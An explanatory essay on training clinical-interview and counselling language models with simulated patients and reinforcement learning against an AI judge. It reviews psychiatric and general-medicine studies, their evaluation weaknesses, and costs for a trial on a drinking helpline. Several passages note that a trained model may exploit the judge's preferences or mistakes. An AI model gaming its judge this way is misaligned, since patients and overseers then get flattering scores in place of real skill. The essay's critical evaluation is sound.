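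Developers often add a filter that checks a model's output before the user sees it. A filter can block a dangerous prescription because the drug's name appears in the text. But if the model never asks whether a patient has thought about suicide, every message may be harmless, so the filter has nothing to block.

Catching an omission requires a record of what the conversation should have covered. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a checklist that keeps the model from ending an interview until it has covered the required topics, a second system that looks for warning signs nobody has followed up, and a clinician who checks the result. The drinking line could easily add a checklist. Before the counsellor ends a call, software could check whether the counsellor has asked about safety and, if not, tell it to ask.

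A checklist only covers questions that someone thought of in advance. It would make the counsellor ask about driving, but not notice that a caller has twice mentioned being alone with a baby in the evenings. The counsellor could also satisfy the checklist with a careless question, so experts still need to read some of the calls.

### Objections and replies

Psychiatrists know what each disorder is supposed to look like, so they may portray it too neatly. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next steps are tests with professional actors and then real patients. The bias could favour the trained model in particular, because it learned from cases written by a language model, which are probably too neat as well.

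Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, so nobody knows how well two would have agreed. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists agreed poorly even with a shared rubric. The researchers reply that this affects both models equally. That is a good defence of the main result, since random scoring errors push a comparison towards 50% and the trained model still won 77% of the pairs. The argument is weaker for the absolute scores, because another panel might not have rated the trained model as satisfactory. The 18 skill ratings were also so closely correlated that the researchers suspect a halo effect or redundant items.

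The main automatic evaluator came from the same model family as the training judge, so the trained model may have learned preferences specific to that family. When GPT-5.6-Luna rescored the simulated interviews, the gain in the combined score fell from 0.270 to 0.165 but was still significant. However, nobody compared GPT-5.6-Luna's judgments with the psychiatrists'. The blinded trial is much stronger evidence against this objection than the rescoring.

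The study also didn't include human clinicians or larger models, so it can't show whether the trained model is good enough to use. The untrained model usually stopped after about eight turns, despite instructions to take a structured history. Forcing it to cover a checklist before finishing might have produced some of the same improvement without any training, but the study didn't try this simpler remedy.

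### The method in general medicine

The psychiatric study builds on *ResidencyRL* (August 2026), earlier work by an overlapping team. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues trained the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 cases, nearly all of them general medical consultations. They used a similar reward, but added up the penalties, to a maximum of 3, instead of taking the largest.

Physicians compared transcripts from before and after training for 97 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. Both models ran inside a system that experts had already tuned around the untrained model, so it was not a weak baseline. Physicians preferred the trained model most often for how completely it gathered information (90.7% of cases).

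This is higher than the 76.7% in the psychiatric trial, but it is weaker evidence about real patients because the patients in these transcripts were simulated. The physicians judged 99 of 100 simulated encounters realistic, which suggests the transcripts were well written. But a transcript can read well even if a real patient would have needed four times as many questions.

The gains were small on two outside tests that count correct diagnoses: accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on exam questions and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on hospital records. Either gain could be due to chance. Liévin and colleagues also report that their automatic evaluator was biased towards the trained model.

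In adversarial cases, the trained model missed a critical question 43.5% of the time, down from 65.5% before training, and a warning sign 31.5% of the time, down from 45.5%. It underestimated the urgency in 4.5% of cases, about the same as the 4.0% before training. The psychiatric model improved more on urgency, perhaps partly because it started out much worse.

One of the paper's example conversations shows how a simulated patient can produce a wrong record. The simulator is instructed to answer only the first question when the model asks several at once. The model asks a woman in one message whether she smokes, drinks or uses drugs, and she answers no, although her profile lists weekend drinking. The model doesn't ask again. Oncologists who reviewed a separate set of cases also noticed that the trained model repeatedly asked several questions in one message, and worried that this would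 overwhelm patients and leave their answers incomplete.

### Real users and outcomes

Liévin and colleagues call it an open question whether skills learned in simulation transfer reliably to real patients. Some related evidence comes from *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose medical model first imitated 1,000 dialogues and then practised with a simulated patient using GRPO, under random limits on conversation length. Liévin and colleagues say that this work validated the model's questioning with real patients, but they give no figures.

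They also cite a feasibility study of AMIE, an earlier Google system, with real patients in a primary care clinic, and call its results on safety and clinical reasoning promising. The original AMIE learned by imitating consultations it had generated with simulated patients. Its success is encouraging for simulated practice, but the study did not test reinforcement learning against a judge, which gives a model far more opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

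Outside medicine, people have used assistants trained with simulated users for tasks they chose entirely or largely themselves. In the CollabLLM study, for example, they used one to write documents. These users could judge the results for themselves, which callers to the drinking line can't fully do.

The outcome that matters in therapy is whether people get better. Schmidgall and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which Therabot, a fine-tuned therapy chatbot, reduced depression and anxiety. Such trials are therefore feasible, and their results can contradict every earlier test. If callers drink as much as before, even after calls that follow the protocol perfectly, the protocol is at fault, and no judge or simulator could have revealed that.

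The drinking line could start with a small version of the psychiatric trial. It would need outside experts, because its own two helped shape the judge. Some could play 20 callers, each once with the untrained counsellor and once with the trained one, while others score the 40 calls blind. If each call takes 15 minutes to hold and 15 to score, this would take 20 hours of expert time and cost $3,000 at the rate assumed earlier. The trained counsellor would have to win at least 15 of the 20 pairs for a statistically significant result. If its true win rate were 77%, as in the psychiatric trial, it would have about a two-in-three chance of doing so. A full 60 pairs would cost $9,000, as much as all the expert time spent on building and checking the reward model.

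Both models should have the protocol in their prompts. The calls should not have a fixed number of turns, since a limit of ten would have hidden the difference between 16 turns and 60. The experts should also know which facts to hold back, and the team should check the transcripts for hints.

Measuring outcomes takes far more people. Suppose 30% of callers cut down on drinking after talking to the untrained model and 40% after talking to the trained one. The team would need about 350 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and would have to reach them again some weeks later. Before recruiting anyone, the team should have a trained human counsellor ready to take over a call when the model misses a danger.
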